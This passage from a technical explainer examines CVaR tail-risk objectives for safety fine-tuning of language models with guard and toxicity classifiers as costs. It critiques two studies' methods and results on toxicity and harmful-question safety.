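Ranking by $p$ orders responses by the guard's confidence, not by severity, so the tail can include the advice to scratch cars and leave out the earlier story with the poison recipe. Saturation also shrinks the differences in $p$ within the tail. Responses at 0.97 and 0.9997 differ by 0.03 in $p$ but by 4.6 in log-odds. Log-odds preserve the ranking, so they would select the same tail, but they would separate those two responses more clearly.

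Harmful responses that the guard confidently rates as safe rarely enter the tail. If a training step scores 256 responses together and $a = 0.05$, the tail holds 13 of them, and a harmful response at $p = 0.02$ stays out as long as 13 others have a higher $p$. A reward of $1-p$ would at least give it a slightly lower reward than a refusal. Taking the tail within each prompt's group of responses makes it easier for such a response to enter, because its $p$ of 0.02 is the highest in the group if the others are refusals at 0.001. But a 5% tail contains a whole response only if the group has at least 20.

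Pooling responses across prompts could also fill the tail with good refusals of harmful requests, because guards tend to score any response as more harmful when the prompt is harmful.

A calibrated $p$ already accounts for how often harm occurs, so a tail objective can favor one policy over another with the same harm rate. Suppose one policy gives 5% of its responses $p = 0.90$ and the rest $p = 0.01$, while a second gives every response $p = 0.0545$. If the guard is calibrated, 5.45% of each policy's responses are harmful. With $a = 0.05$, CVaR is 0.90 for the first policy and 0.0545 for the second, so a tail objective strongly favors the second. Yet the first policy's failures are easier to deal with. A filter that blocks responses with $p$ above 0.5 would remove the high-scoring ones and leave a harm rate of 1%, but it would catch nothing from the second policy.

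### Training on the worst share of a batch

Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to continue texts, some of which began negatively or offensively. In one task it had to complete film reviews positively, and a sentiment classifier provided the reward. In the other it had to complete comments from Wikipedia's talk pages without toxic language, and the reward came from toxic-bert, a toxicity classifier. The reported scores fall well outside the range from 0 to 1, so they are apparently raw classifier scores, not probabilities.

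Each training step sampled 128 responses, each to a different prompt. For the first 30 steps, PPO trained on all of them so that the policy could also learn from successes. The method then dropped a growing share of the best responses until only the worst 40% remained for reviews and the worst 20% for comments. It reached those shares after 95% of the steps, so the full tail objective applied only to about the last 10 of 194 steps for reviews and the last 15 of 288 for comments.

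On the hardest test prompts, the average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 after tail training. The standard deviations over three seeds were 0.37 and 0.51, so the gain is uncertain. On the comments, the non-toxicity score rose from 1.69 to 2.06, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.06. If that score is the log-odds of a non-toxic text, these averages correspond to toxicity probabilities of about 16% and 11%.

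Those results don't measure CVaR. "Hardest" refers to the prompt's own score, so they show how the policy does on average after a bad opening, not how bad its worst continuations of any one prompt are. The policy also improved on ordinary prompts. In a third task, with text from the web, the non-toxicity score rose by 0.29 over all prompts and by 0.39 on the hardest ones in a single-seed comparison. The text became slightly less fluent. On reviews, perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds a reference text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

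### Training for several tail shares

A newer study, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measures the tail of the responses themselves. It computes CVaR for each prompt, using 32 sampled responses in training and 64 in testing. The study trains a single policy that takes the tail share as an input, so a user can choose the share after training.

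They also used toxic-bert, but converted its output to a probability with a sigmoid. For answers to harmful questions, they used the raw output of a separate cost model. They trained their policy on tail shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For comparison, they trained a separate policy for each share with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The table gives results for Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, at two shares not used in training. Lower toxicity and higher safety scores are better. The safety score is the cost with its sign reversed.

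| Policy | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% | Safety score, worst 20% | Safety score, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.460 | 0.400 | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 0.105 | 0.086 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained on the worst 50% | 0.174 | 0.083 | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 0.292 | 0.094 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Single policy for all shares | 0.105 | 0.083 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

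After training on the worst 10% of outputs, the worst fifth of outputs was about a third as toxic as after training on the worst 90%, while average toxicity over the worst 80% barely differed. The study has no baseline trained on the plain average, so the worst-90% policy is its closest equivalent to ordinary training. The pattern held for a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the safety score of the worst fifth was 8.59 after training on the worst 10% and 5.58 after training on the worst 70%.

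The toxicity figures also show that tail training made the worst responses less toxic and the middle ones more toxic, much like replacing a few obvious failures with responses that are all equally uncertain. The middle three fifths, found by subtracting the worst fifth from the worst 80%, had an average toxicity of about 0.08 for the policy trained on the worst 10% and 0.03 for the one trained on the worst 90%. Whether tail training reduced the number of toxic texts depends on toxic-bert's calibration, which the study doesn't report.

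Liu, Wu and colleagues apply CVaR to the reward after subtracting the KL penalty, which has a weight of 0.05. A response with toxicity 0.9 that is equally likely under the trained and reference policies gets −0.9. A response with toxicity 0.5 that training has made $e^{10}$ times as likely gets −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.0, so it counts as worse. If a guard's verdict replaced the toxicity score, all unsafe responses would have the same cost, and the penalty alone would decide their order.

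Second, the evaluation relies mostly on the same classifiers that supplied the rewards. Liu, Wu and colleagues also had another language model, Gemma 4, grade safety, and it rated the single policy about as safe as the separately trained ones. They report no Gemma 4 grades for the comparison between training on the worst 10% and on the worst 90%, and no human labels. Some of the reported standard deviations also look wrong. The untrained model's are the same to two decimals for toxicity, sentiment and safety scores, although the safety scores span a much wider range.

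There is no accepted procedure for choosing $a$ either. Liu, Wu and colleagues note that work on energy systems often uses values between 0.01 and 0.1, and that users of CVaR usually set $a$ by regulation or by trying several values.

No published study appears to compare a verdict, a probability and log-odds as the cost under a tail objective. The two studies that used toxic-bert come closest, since one apparently trained on its raw scores and the other on its probabilities. But they used different policies, text lengths, tail shares and definitions of the tail, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of converting raw scores to probabilities.
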